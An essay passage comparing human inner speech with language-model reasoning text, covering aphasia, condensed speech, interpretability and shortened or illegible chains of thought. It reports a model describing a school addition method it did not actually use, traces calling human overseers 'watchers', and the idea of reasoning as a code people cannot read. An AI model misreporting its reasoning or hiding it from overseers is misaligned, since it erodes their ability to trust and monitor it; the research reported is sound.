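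So the experiment no longer supports the claim that only language can combine the two kinds of information. It also shows that occupying speech is an imprecise way to test whether thinking depends on language. Kean and colleagues argue that researchers must also use an equally difficult task without words, and show that the speech task impairs performance more. They add that repeating syllables mostly occupies brain areas for hearing and articulating speech, which are separate from the areas for words and grammar.

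The psychologist Gary Lupyan and the philosopher Andy Clark argue instead that words change how other mental processes work. In an experiment by Lupyan and Emily Ward, people saw a faint picture with one eye while flickering patterns shown to the other eye made it hard to notice. They were more likely to notice a pumpkin if they had just heard the word "pumpkin", and less likely if they had heard the name of something else. Lupyan and Clark think a word gives the visual system a prediction to test.

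Clark, like Baldo and colleagues, also cites a finding about chimpanzees. Chimpanzees that had learned to associate a plastic token with an abstract relation such as "same" could then match pairs of objects by that relation, for example matching two cups with two shoes rather than with a cup and a shoe, while other chimpanzees could not. Clark argues that the token turns an abstract relation into an object, so the animal can compare two relations as easily as two objects.

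All of this is compatible with the aphasia evidence, because it doesn't make words the medium of thought. Kean and colleagues accept that people use words to store partial results, but say that digits and diagrams can do the same, and that whether words do it better is an open question. Watumull's reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, goes much further, claiming that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. That is hard to reconcile with S.A.'s scores, unless whatever he was using counts as a language.

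### Growing up with language

S.A. lost his language in middle age, after decades of learning arithmetic, logic and much else from people who talked to him, so his case cannot show that he would have learned to reason without language. Varley and colleagues acknowledge that children may need number words to learn about numbers, and perhaps grammar as a model for other systems with a similar structure, even if adults can then do without either.

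Fedorenko and colleagues point to deaf children whose hearing parents don't know a sign language. Some of these children have little or no access to language for years, which delays some kinds of reasoning and does other harm. But they can still learn mathematics, follow chains of cause and effect, and acquire a rich knowledge of the world. Brain imaging also suggests that the language network is separate from the systems for reasoning by about age four.

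Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, whose case poses a bigger problem for that answer. She was born deaf to a hearing family in a rural area and had no hearing aids, schooling or language until she was 32. She then learned many words but very little grammar. She did as well as most people, or better, at jigsaw puzzles and at copying patterns with coloured blocks. On a test of visual patterns, she solved all the items that could be completed by eye but only 20 per cent of those that required working out a relation between shapes.

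Language may be the reason, but Chelsea also missed everything that people learn at school and through conversation. Her parents scored normally with little schooling, so schooling alone is a poor explanation. But little schooling is not the same as none, and she is only one person. The evidence from aphasia therefore supports the claim that an adult with a mature mind can reason with very little language. How much language a person needs to develop this ability is still unsettled.

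In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan et al. (2026) argue that language plays a large role in the intelligence of both people and machines. They describe language as a compressed description of the world, so any sufficiently powerful system that learns from it will recover many of the concepts and causes that human thought relies on. Language models are the extreme case because they learn almost entirely from text, but they don't necessarily compute in words.

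### Tracing a model's unwritten steps

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for following some of the computation inside a forward pass. They trained a second set of components, called features, to imitate parts of the model with only a few active at a time. Each feature tended to respond to something people can recognise, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given text, an attribution graph shows which features were active and how strongly each affected the others and the next token. Because the graph describes an imitation, the researchers checked it by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

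In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it continued with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin", though the model never wrote "Texas". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was partly reasoning in two steps and partly relying on a simple association.

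Another case was a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended with "rabbit". Although the model produces one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended with "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended with "green". Earlier parts of the line changed to suit the new ending, so the planned word was affecting the text several tokens before it appeared.

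The third case was the sum 36 + 59. The model used two methods at once. One estimated that the answer was about 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but nothing in the graph corresponded to it. Presumably the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations and learned to do sums separately, because training to predict the next token rewarded any method that worked. People also misreport how they reached an answer, though not necessarily for the same reason.

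These steps were wordless in the sense that the model wrote no tokens for them. It is less clear whether they were wordless in a stronger sense, since "Texas" is the researchers' label for a feature, and the model learned that feature from text. One result suggests that the features aren't simply English words. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features for smallness and opposites were active each time, and other features determined the language of the answer. This resembles the old idea of a language of thought that is separate from any spoken language.

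The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the texts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The graphs also don't show how attention selects earlier tokens. Gurnee and colleagues' 2026 work on a workspace in Claude gives the findings some support. They used a different method and also found unwritten intermediate steps that the model's answers depended on.

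### How long a wordless thought can last

People and models both compute a great deal without words, but a person can continue for much longer. To find a rule, G.S. had to form a guess, test it on the next list, and keep or abandon it after hearing whether he was right. His answers were lists of numbers that did not state his guess. The researchers sometimes invited him to sketch it, but the task did not require this. A chess player can study a position for ten minutes, reject three plans and choose a fourth before she touches a piece. Some of this may happen in inner speech, and nobody has timed a line of thought known to contain none, because Hurlburt's beeper catches only single moments. But each wordless step can start from the result of the one before, without the person having to put that result into words first.

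A standard model's wordless computation ends with each forward pass, although later passes can use results stored in the key-value cache. This lets a model plan a rhyme at a line break and use the plan as it writes the next line. A single pass is easily enough to find the capital of the state containing Dallas, which takes one step to Texas and another to Austin. But a long chain of dependent steps needs more layers than the model has, unless the model writes something down along the way or its designers have built it for latent reasoning.

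A student asked for a one-word answer can think in silence for five minutes before giving it. A standard language model that has to answer in one word, without reasoning tokens, must choose the first token of that word in the same forward pass that reads the last token of the question.

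## Condensed inner speech and shortened reasoning text

People can think in words while leaving most of them out. Someone looking for her keys may silently say "Coat?", but to ask another person she would need something like "Could I have left my keys in the coat I wore yesterday?" Language models can also shorten their reasoning text when a prompt or their training leads them to, and the result often looks like a person's notes to herself.

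### Leaving out what the thinker already knows

Vygotsky thought that speech shrinks in this way as it becomes internal because the speaker and the listener are the same person. That person already knows the subject, so she can drop it and keep the predicate, the part of a sentence that adds something new about the subject. For example, someone looking for her keys might think "Coat?" without mentioning the keys or the search.

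Vygotsky thought that the words left in condensed inner speech came to mean more. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's review *Inner Speech* gives the example of "interview". The word publicly means an appointment, but in inner speech it can also carry the speaker's worries and hopes about it and the need to prepare. Vygotsky called this private content the word's sense.

Fernyhough describes two extreme forms of inner speech. In expanded inner speech, people talk to themselves much as they would talk to someone else, in words they seem to hear and often with questions and answers. Condensed inner speech has lost most of its grammar and sound, and is close to thinking in bare meanings. He proposes that inner speech is normally condensed and that stress or difficulty brings back the expanded form.

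Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues (2019), in *The ConDialInt Model*, treat condensation as one of three ways inner speech varies. Another is dialogality, which ranges from a monologue in one's own voice to an imagined conversation that includes other people's voices. The third is intentionality, which ranges from deliberate inner speech, such as repeating a phone number, to words that come up unintentionally while the mind wanders.

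Their model, like Vicente and Martínez-Manrique's account of unsymbolized thinking, explains condensation by how early the brain stops the process of speaking. If the brain stops early, the thinker has a message with hardly any wording. If the brain gets as far as planning the speech movements, it can predict how they would sound, and according to the model that prediction is the inner voice.

A brain-imaging study in the same paper gives this part of the model limited support. When participants' minds wandered in words, areas of the lower frontal lobes were more active than during deliberate inner speech, and areas of the left temporal lobe were less active. Grandchamp and colleagues say this probably reflects condensation, since people describe wandering thoughts as faint and fleeting. But mind wandering differs from concentration in many other ways, and the researchers tested condensation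 only informally.

### Questionnaires and slips of the tongue

Most attempts to measure condensation rely on asking people about it. *Shot through with voices* describes the Varieties of Inner Speech Questionnaire, in which people rate from 1 to 6 how well each of 18 statements applies to them, including one about thinking in "brief phrases and single words rather than full sentences". Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that 36.1 per cent of students' responses indicated at least some condensed inner speech, while 77.2 per cent indicated inner speech that goes back and forth like a conversation. Participants in Hurlburt's beeper studies likewise usually report complete sentences when they catch themselves speaking silently.

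These results don't fit well with the proposal that inner speech is normally condensed. Its defenders can reply that people don't notice highly condensed speech as speech. The unsymbolized thinking that Hurlburt found may even be condensed speech that the brain stopped very early. But if wordless thoughts count as inner speech, it is hard to say what evidence could show that inner speech usually comes in full sentences.

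The wording of the questions matters too. *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech* adapted the questionnaire for a smartphone study that asked people at random moments of the day whether their thinking was "shortened" compared with their normal speech aloud. Someone might agree because she had used fewer words, or because the same words had gone by faster.

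Slips of the tongue offer a less direct measure. People who recite tongue-twisters aloud make two kinds of error more often than chance would predict. They tend to produce real words, so "reef" turns into "leaf" more readily than "wreath" turns into "leath". They also confuse similar sounds, so "reef" turns into "leaf" more readily than into "beef". Gary Oppenheim and Gary Dell had people recite silently and report their slips, and found only the preference for real words. This suggests that inner speech contains the words but loses some of the detail of their sounds. Martin Corley and colleagues, however, found that people also confused similar sounds in silent recitation. Oppenheim and Dell later found the same when people silently mouthed the words, so the amount of detail may depend on how close a person comes to speaking. The experiments on silent recitation all depend on people noticing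 and reporting their own mistakes.

### Four thousand words a minute

If inner speech leaves words out, it should take less time than speech aloud. Most studies find that it is faster, though some find no difference, and greater speed doesn't necessarily mean that anything is missing. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, found that even expanded inner speech was faster than speech aloud, which they attributed to the time it takes to move the mouth. Their participants timed themselves, so the measurements are hard to check. In the three counting experiments of *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, people who counted quickly aloud also counted quickly in silence, and people got further silently than aloud in only one experiment. Counting leaves little to condense, since each number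 depends on the one before.

*The Rate of Inner Speech* (Korba, 1990) is often cited for a much larger figure of about 4,000 words a minute, more than 25 times the speed of ordinary conversation. Korba's participants solved verbal problems silently while he recorded electrical activity in the muscles used for speech. Afterwards they reported the fragments of inner speech they had used, then expanded them into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. The figure is based on the words in the full statements.

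Suppose someone solves a puzzle in a second and a half with only the words "no, too long" in her mind, a rate of 120 words a minute. If she then needs 100 words to explain what she meant, the rate for the same second and a half becomes 4,000 words a minute. Ben Gaskin's slides *Egocentric Speech in Children and Machines* cite Korba's figure of 4,000 words a minute with the necessary qualification that it refers to inner speech expanded to its written equivalent. Even so, people explain their thinking afterwards, and when asked for a full account they may include steps they skipped or never put into words. Korba's figure is therefore an estimate of how much writing it takes to spell out a thought, not of the speed of an inner voice.

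### Where a model's wording comes from

Language models, by contrast, learn from text that people wrote for other people, and a writer has to mention whatever readers do not already know. Gaskin points out that such text differs from both spoken language and inner speech, and that it probably contains fewer remarks on what is self-evident. Written prose therefore omits what any reader would know, while inner speech omits what only the thinker knows.

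Training for correct answers then changes the text. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) traces this kind of training back to STaR, a 2022 method in which a model writes many reasoning texts and developers train it further on those that reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Neither method rewards clarity, so the text can lose words that only a reader needs.

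The same training doesn't necessarily make the text short, because a long text that ends in the right answer earns as much as a short one. Developers who want shorter text can charge for length. In its simplest form, the reward is

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of reasoning tokens)

where λ is a small number that the developers choose. If λ is 0.0001, a text of 3,000 tokens costs 0.3 and a text of 1,000 tokens costs 0.1. Cutting the first to the length of the second pays off unless it lowers the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points. A larger λ makes the model give up more accuracy for the same saving.

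### How much text a model can do without

Prompts alone can shorten reasoning text a great deal. *Chain of Draft* (2025) is based on how people jot down only the essentials when they work something out. Its prompt asks the model for a very short draft of each step instead of full sentences. The paper reports accuracy similar to that of full reasoning text, or better, on tests of arithmetic, common sense and the manipulation of symbols. According to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), the drafts used as little as 7.6 per cent of the tokens. The prompt doesn't limit the number of steps, however, so a model could make up for short steps by writing more of them.

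Other methods keep only part of the reasoning. *Sketch-of-Thought* (2025) gives the model different styles of note for different problems, such as symbols for arithmetic and chains of key terms for questions that connect several facts. The survey describes a method that estimates how many tokens each question needs. It cut the text by about two thirds on mathematical tasks, with small losses of accuracy. In LightThinker, also covered in the survey, the model turns each finished thought into a few summary tokens and continues from those. Its accuracy was close to that of full text on four sets of test questions.

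*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) proposes a reason why reasoning text can be shortened only so far. It assumes that each problem has a token complexity for a given model, meaning a minimum number of tokens the model must write to get the answer right. Ideally, a model would write exactly that minimum for every problem it can solve and nothing for the rest. On a set of mathematics problems, asking models to be concise made their text 1.2 to 1.4 times shorter, while the ideal allocation would have made it 3.2 to 11.2 times shorter with no loss of accuracy. No real model could reach that ideal without knowing in advance how hard each problem will be. The sharp threshold is also a simplification, since the same model can get a problem right in one attempt and wrong in the next.

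The minimum number of tokens also depends on the model. In one comparison, Anthropic's smaller Haiku model needed 42.4 tokens on average and its larger Sonnet model needed 17.9, with similar accuracy.

*Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought* (2025) uses the most extreme prompt, which instructs the model to "process and solve problems fully in your hidden layer thinking" and to write the bare minimum. This can make a model write less, but it can't give the network more layers, so any step the model no longer writes has to fit into the remaining forward passes.

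### A worked example

A library buys 47 boxes of 18 books. It sends back 258 damaged books and shares the rest equally among its 7 branches, which already had 136 books each. How many books does each branch have now? The table gives five versions of the reasoning text for this problem, ordered from most content to least.

| Form | Reasoning text | Most sums in a row without a written result |
|---|---|---|
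| Full | The boxes contain 47 × 18 = 846 books. After the library sends back the damaged ones, 846 − 258 = 588 are left. Each branch gets 588 ÷ 7 = 84 of them, so it now has 84 + 136 = 220. | 1 |
| Condensed | 47 × 18 = 846; −258 = 588; ÷7 = 84; +136 = 220 | 1 |
| Results only | 846, 588, 84, 220 | 1 |
| One result missing | 846, 84, 220 | 2 |
| Over-condensed | Boxes, damaged, branches, old stock: 220 | 4 |

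The condensed version fits Vygotsky's description well. It drops the books, the library and the branches, which every step is about, and keeps what each step adds. No information is lost, because the question is still in the text and the model can read it again at every pass. Even the bare results are enough for a model that can infer the next sum from the question.

If the shortened text omits 588, the model has to subtract 258 from 846 and divide by 7 before it can write 84. A strong model may manage that, while a weak one may need steps that even the full version leaves out, such as calculating 940 − 94 to get 846.

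The over-condensed version has more words than the list of results but much less of the state, because no token in it contains 846, 588 or 84. Suppose the model has 40 layers and needs 12 for each sum. It would have 846 at layer 12, 588 at layer 24 and 84 at layer 36, but it would need 48 layers to reach 220. Writing "damaged" or "branches" along the way gives it more passes, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a later pass can use a cached result only in the layers above the one that produced it. If the model wrote 846, it could use that number from the first layer, with all 40 layers available for the next sum. Without it, the model will still write some number after "old stock", since it always produces a next token, and that number may look as plausible as 220.

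A person could silently say "boxes, damaged, branches" and still arrive at 220 if she kept 846 and 588 in working memory. She might well have to repeat the numbers to herself, which would put them back into words, although she could also picture the digits. The contrast with a model is clearer in ordinary thinking, where the reasons behind a silent "no, too expensive" stay in mind without words. A model can leave something out of its reasoning text only if later passes can get it from other tokens or work it out again in their layers.

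### Reasoning text that people cannot follow

Some shortened reasoning text is easy to follow, but other reasoning text is so strange that it is unclear whether it is shortened at all. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, gave 14 models difficult science questions and had another model grade how hard their reasoning text was to read. All the reasoning models except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote text that made little sense and then gave a clear answer. The text usually began clearly and became harder to follow towards the end. On a question about a chemical reaction, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning began in normal English and ended with phrases such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1 by reinforcement learning, almost never did this.

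Some of R1's illegibility may have come from the computers that ran the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment through a different hosting company, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No text scored above 5, whereas 29.4 per cent had scored above 7 in the original. Another researcher found that grading models disagreed with one another and may have marked down Chinese words that made sense in context. However, there is independent evidence that training can make reasoning text illegible. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* trained small models on mathematics under various conditions, including limits on length. Several setups, especially those that made sampling more random, produced high accuracy together with nonsensical tokens.

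Some odd text does look like condensed speech. Jose quotes a trace from a programming task in which the model wrote "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." The last two sentences leave out their subjects, which are clear from context. He also describes traces from OpenAI's o3 in which "watchers" referred to human overseers. A reader who had not seen other traces would not know this, much as a stranger would not know what "interview" means to someone who dreads one.

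Jose cites a result that could explain how training produces such fragments. In reinforcement learning, developers can update the model on only the 20% of tokens it was least sure of, and performance sometimes improves. These uncertain tokens tend to move the reasoning to a new step, while predictable tokens complete a step already begun. If training acts mainly on the uncertain tokens, the words around them could degrade. This would resemble Vygotsky's rule, except that the words lost would be the predictable ones rather than those expressing what the thinker already knows.

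The other reading, which is worth taking seriously, is that the strange words are a private code, in which "marinade" or "illusions" stands for something a reader cannot guess. A person's notes puzzle other people because part of the meaning stays in the writer's memory. A model has no such memory, so if an unreadable passage helps it, whatever helps must be in the tokens, in a form the network can use and a person can't.

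Jose tested whether the passages help by cutting off the reasoning text of QwQ, a model from Alibaba, where it became hard to read. The model then had to answer at once, and wrong answers rose by 36 per cent. A commenter on his post objected that the cut also removed any sensible reasoning that came later. Jose got similar results when he repeated the test with smaller sections of text, but this only partly answers the objection, because the model still lost everything after the cut.

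He also took 100 attempts by QwQ at each question and checked whether the less readable ones were more often right. The average correlation was 0.061, close to zero. An efficient code should have done better than plain language, so Jose thinks the less readable text is unlikely to be one. He favours the explanation called vestigial reasoning, in which training reinforced tokens only because they occurred in successful attempts. In Jose's version, such tokens may still prompt the model to continue, while the useful work happens inside the network. Caleb Biddulph, who introduced the term, replied that by "vestigial" he had meant tokens that no longer do anything for the model. He added that removing them might lower accuracy only because the model isn't used to seeing text without them.

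Condensed speech is the better comparison for the fragments. The evidence so far suggests that the word salad is more likely to be a leftover of training or a fault in running the model than a code, but this evidence comes from a few models and one disputed way of grading. A better test would delete the unreadable parts, train the model on what remains and see whether its accuracy recovers. One commenter gave a 90 per cent chance that accuracy would fall by no more than 3 per cent. Jose expected a larger fall in models whose text is as garbled as o3's. Neither had run the experiment.

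## When the words can be left out

A person can name the capital of France without first saying anything to herself, and a language model can answer without reasoning tokens. The words are optional in both cases, but "optional" can mean that the person or model is able to answer without them, usually does, or answers just as well without them. A model can always answer a long division problem without writing out the steps, but its answer may be wrong. A cashier may count coins in words all day even if she counts just as accurately without them.

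### How often people use inner speech

Bernard Baars, who proposed global workspace theory, once wrote that people talk to themselves at every moment of the waking day. Researchers can check such claims with experience sampling, in which they ask people at random moments what they are experiencing, instead of asking what their experience is usually like.

In Hurlburt's beeper studies, a participant collects about six samples a day, goes through them with the researchers within 24 hours, and repeats this on several more days. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013) explain in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* that people need the repetition because they are bad at describing their experience at first. A beginner may first report that she was saying something to herself. When the interviewer asks for the exact words, she may change this to "thinking" it, and end up unable to tell whether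 there were any words.

Heavey and Hurlburt sampled 30 students this way, chosen from a pool of 407 to cover the whole range of scores on a questionnaire about psychological symptoms. Each student was beeped about ten times, and inner speech was present at 26 per cent of the beeps. Five students reported none, and the highest rate was 75 per cent. In another study, six of 21 people reported none. The median across both studies was 20 per cent. A woman whom Hurlburt and colleagues call Fayth was speaking silently at 17 of her 18 beeps.

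A student who reported no inner speech at ten beeps may still use it sometimes. Someone who uses it a tenth of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance of not using it at any of the ten beeps. But if every student had used inner speech 26 per cent of the time, only one or two of the 30 should have reported none. Five did, and together with the students at the high end, this is good evidence that people differ in how often they use it.

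An earlier beeper study by Klinger and Cox found an inner monologue in about three quarters of samples. Hurlburt and colleagues think this is far too high. Klinger and Cox asked for everything that had been on a participant's mind, back to the earliest thought she could remember well, so a silent sentence from long before the beep would count. Their participants also had no practice in telling silent words from other experiences. According to Hurlburt and colleagues, beginners often mistake unsymbolized thinking for speech. Hurlburt's trained participants reported unsymbolized thinking at about 22 per cent of beeps.

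The longer time window alone could explain much of the gap. Suppose someone talks silently to herself for two seconds out of every eight. A quarter of her beeps will catch her doing so, but whenever she looks back over the last eight seconds, she will find some inner speech. Both figures could then be right about the same person. The effect of the training is harder to judge, because the interviews may make people's reports more accurate or, as critics of the method worry, influence what they report.

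The beeper reports also cast doubt on how much the words contribute. One woman noticed a new restaurant and silently said "Thai food!", evidently after she had already recognised it. Another, Belinda, was waiting for her turn in a conversation and silently said "Let's go to Burger King". She then said "Let's go to KFC" aloud, and noticed the difference only a few seconds later. People who were talking aloud at the beep usually reported no inner speech before or alongside it.

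Much everyday inner speech therefore seems to be a remark on a thought the person already has. But words might matter more when a student is working on a difficult problem, and a random beep will seldom occur at such a moment.

### People who report little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) tested whether having little inner speech puts people at a disadvantage. They proposed the name "anendophasia" for not experiencing inner speech. According to The Psychologist, they hoped the name would help coordinate research, as "aphantasia" had for the lack of visual imagery.

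They recruited participants from a pool of 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think. One item asked whether people thought about problems as a conversation with themselves. One group had 47 people with high scores for inner speech, and the other had 46 with low scores. The groups were similar in age, gender and education. Everyone did four tasks that earlier research had linked to inner speech.

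In the first task, which tested memory, participants saw five written words one after another and typed them in the same order. Some lists contained words that sound alike but look different, some contained words that look alike but sound different, and some contained neither. The table gives the average number of words, out of five, that participants put in the right position.

| Words in the list | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
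|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, such as "plea" and "friend" | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Similar in spelling, such as "rough" and "cough" | 3.72 | 3.52 |
| Similar in sound, such as "bought" and "sort" | 3.43 | 3.02 |

People with more inner speech remembered more words overall. Compared with unrelated words, similar-sounding words reduced recall by 0.67 of a word in people with less inner speech and 0.76 in people with more, a difference too small to be reliable. Nedergaard and Lupyan had thought the effect might be smaller in people with less inner speech, since people who don't repeat words silently have less reason to confuse their sounds. But this group apparently still stored the words by sound, at least in part.

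In the second task, participants saw two pictures and had five seconds to decide whether the names of the objects rhymed. Some rhymes were visible in the spelling, as with "sock" and "clock", and others were not, as with "drawer" and "door". The pictures contained no writing, so participants had to come up with both names and compare their sounds. People with less inner speech were slower and made more mistakes.

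In the third task, participants saw 30 numbers and had to alternate between adding 3 and subtracting 3. One version used colours to show which to do, another used plus and minus signs, and a third gave no cue, so participants had to remember what they had just done. In earlier experiments, people seemed to keep track by talking to themselves. But participants' scores for inner speech were unrelated to how well they switched between adding and subtracting.

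In the fourth task, participants judged whether two black silhouettes, each of a cat or a dog, were physically identical. Lupyan and others had found earlier that people take longer to tell apart two different cats than a cat and a dog that look equally different. If the words "cat" and "dog" cause some of this delay, people with less inner speech should show less of it. Nedergaard and Lupyan found no such relation.

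One explanation for the null results is that people with little inner speech use other methods. In an account by the University of Copenhagen (2024), Nedergaard recalls that some participants tapped with the index finger for one kind of sum and the middle finger for the other. Tapping can keep track of which operation comes next as well as silently saying "add" can, but it can't help anyone judge whether "drawer" rhymes with "door". Both tasks on which the low group did worse depend on how words sound, or are at least easier for people who can use the sounds.

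The null results are weaker evidence than the differences. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium to large gap between the groups, about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Nedergaard and Lupyan also did not publish their analysis plan before collecting the data.

A published commentary accepts that the study is an original contribution but objects that it provides no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech entirely. The objection is sound. People who averaged 3.5 or less on the questions about inner speech were in the low group, and those who averaged about 4.25 or more were in the high group. The questionnaire measures how much people tend to use inner speech, and someone who seldom uses it may still be able to. The low group also showed an effect of similar sounds, which suggests that its members had silent words. So the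 study shows what goes with having less inner speech but leaves open the case of a person with none.

Ren, Wang and Jarrold (2016), in *Individual Differences in Frequency of Inner Speech*, asked 367 Chinese students how often they talked to themselves silently in 16 kinds of situation. Of these, 164 also took tests of reasoning and of executive functioning, the control of attention and actions. Their scores were related mainly to how often they silently gave themselves instructions and reminders. How often they criticised or praised themselves was related mainly to anxiety and impulsivity. These links leave the cause uncertain, because self-instruction may affect reasoning, or people who reason differently may instruct themselves differently.

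### Harder tasks bring the words back

Researchers can hear private speech, so they don't have to rely on anyone's report of it. Children talk to themselves more as a task gets harder, and Liang and colleagues note a similar pattern at any age. Citing work by Duncan and others, they write that people talk aloud to themselves a lot when they first struggle with a demanding task and less as they become good at it.

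Difficulty also seems to bring back the inner voice in silent reading. *Inner Speech* describes an experiment in which people heard a conversation between a fast speaker and a slow one, then read passages that the two had supposedly written. When the text was difficult, people read the slow speaker's passages more slowly, even in silence, as if they were hearing the voice. When it was easy, most silent readers showed no effect, but those who reported vivid imagery did, so a person's habits matter as well as the difficulty of the text.

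Talking more during hard tasks doesn't prove that the talk is necessary. Three- and four-year-olds commented aloud on what they were doing more often when someone else was in the room, so some of their private speech depended on having company. In a study of 5- to 17-year-olds, only the five-year-olds did better when they talked aloud more, although the older ones still talked aloud.

Adults seem to need words less than children do in planning puzzles, such as moving rings between pegs to match a pattern. *Inner Speech* suggests that children may use words to make up for a weaker memory for shapes and positions. A child may have to tell herself that the red ring goes first, while an adult can picture the next few moves. Adults also seem able to reason logically without inner speech. In experiments, repeating words to block inner speech generally disrupts logical reasoning no more than tapping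 out a spatial pattern does.

### Switching off the reasoning tokens

Other people partly decide whether a model leaves out the words. A developer can often switch off its reasoning tokens or instruct it to answer at once, and the company that sells the model chooses the default. Models without special training in reasoning sometimes write to themselves without being asked. When Liang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, lists to recall in order, they noticed remarks in its output that resembled private speech.

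The early evidence that written steps help came largely from arithmetic, as in the step-by-step test with GPT-3. With models of that period, most of the gain was in mathematics and symbol manipulation. Writing out the steps made much less difference on questions that mainly test knowledge. One would expect this if the tokens serve as the model's state, since a long sum can need dozens of dependent steps, far more than a question of fact.

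These results are out of date. Pachocki and colleagues found that better initial training lets newer models do more without written steps, so a list of tasks that required reasoning tokens in 2022 is a poor guide to which tasks require them in 2026. It is more informative to measure how many dependent steps a problem can have before a given model starts to fail without writing out its reasoning.

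Suppose a model has to square a number, add 1, keep only the last two digits, and repeat. Starting from 3, it should get 10, 1, 2, 5, 26, 77 and 30. If the model has 60 layers and each round takes eight, it can do at most seven rounds in one forward pass. If it could write down each result, it could go on for hundreds of rounds.

The layer counts are invented, and a real model might start to make mistakes well before it ran out of layers. It might also have learned a shortcut. Round eight gives 1 again, so the same six numbers repeat from round two onwards. A model that had learned this could work out that round 1,000 gives 5 without doing the rounds in between. A problem needs reasoning tokens only if the shortest method the model can carry out is too long for one pass, and that method may have far fewer steps than the textbook one.

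### How long a model reasons

Several companies now let developers set how much a model reasons, or let the model decide. Ideally, a model would write no reasoning for easy questions and more as questions get harder, as people seem to do with inner speech.

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1's reasoning text usually has the same structure. R1 states the goal, breaks the problem into parts and reaches a provisional answer, then goes over the problem again, often several times. Some of these later rounds try a new approach, but many return to one that R1 has already examined, a pattern Marjanović and colleagues call rumination.

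For each mathematics problem, Marjanović and colleagues found a range of reasoning lengths in which R1 was most accurate. Longer reasoning texts ended in a right answer substantially less often. Two other open models, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, also had such a range, although GPT-OSS reasons in a very different pattern. Some of the decline may come from attempts that were long because the model had already gone wrong, so it doesn't prove that the extra tokens do harm. But the researchers also found that limiting the number of tokens could make R1 much cheaper to run with little loss of accuracy, so R1 was evidently writing many tokens that it could have left out.

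R1 couldn't save those tokens by itself. When Marjanović and colleagues put a token limit in the prompt, R1 had trouble keeping to it. In a small trial, they trained a model with rewards for staying within a limit and found a trade-off between obeying the limit and answering correctly. R1 also reasoned for significantly longer about moral and cultural questions in English than in Chinese, so the length of its reasoning text depends on things other than a question's difficulty.

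The closest comparison with people uses sentences that readers find hard. In a garden-path sentence, the first words lead the reader to a structure that turns out to be wrong. Most people who read "While the cook washed the dog waited outside" first think the cook is washing the dog. A comparative illusion, such as "More people have visited Paris than I have", sounds fine until the reader tries to work out what it means.

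Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 both kinds of sentence, along with simple control sentences. R1 wrote longer reasoning texts for the sentences that people find harder, and the researchers describe the match with human difficulty as strong. But R1 often wrote far more than the simple sentences needed and kept returning to the same points, whereas someone reading an ordinary sentence about a cook and a dog understands it and moves on.

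Reasoning text, like private speech, tends to get longer as tasks get harder. But people often say nothing to themselves during easy tasks, while R1 still writes reasoning text. Its training rewarded right answers without necessarily penalizing extra words. The match on hard sentences is weak evidence that R1 and human readers have the same difficulty with them. R1 learned from text written by people, including discussions of sentences like these, and may write more about them for that reason.

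Practice also affects inner speech and reasoning tokens differently. Someone who has solved a type of puzzle fifty times will probably have stopped muttering over it. A model's weights normally stay the same after release, so solving the puzzle in fifty separate conversations doesn't prepare it any better for the next one. Its reasoning text will get shorter only if a developer trains it further or changes its instructions.

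### Other routes to the same answer

People who can't or don't use inner speech can often reach the same answer by another method. Nedergaard's participants used their fingers, adults solving a planning puzzle may picture the next moves, and the men with severe aphasia reasoned with digits. Some of these methods are slower or less accurate, and for rhymes there may be no good substitute for the sounds of words.

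A model also has some choice of method if a problem fits into one forward pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers without writing out the steps, using a method few readers would have guessed.

R1 seems to have less choice about how it reasons in tasks where people would rely on pictures. Marjanović and colleagues asked it to draw objects with keyboard characters and to simulate simple physical events. It relied heavily on symbols and mathematics in its reasoning, even on tasks a person would find intuitive. R1 could name the important parts of an object, but it failed to put them together properly or to improve on a first draft. A person sketching a dog, by contrast, can look at the sketch and see that the legs are too short.

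The difference is clearest when a problem needs more dependent steps than a forward pass allows. A person doing twenty rounds of squaring might use words, but she could also picture the digits, move beads on an abacus or take longer. Most people would soon want a pencil because their memory is limited, but they would never have to use language. A standard language model has to write tokens, and even if it used a calculator program, the results would come back as tokens.

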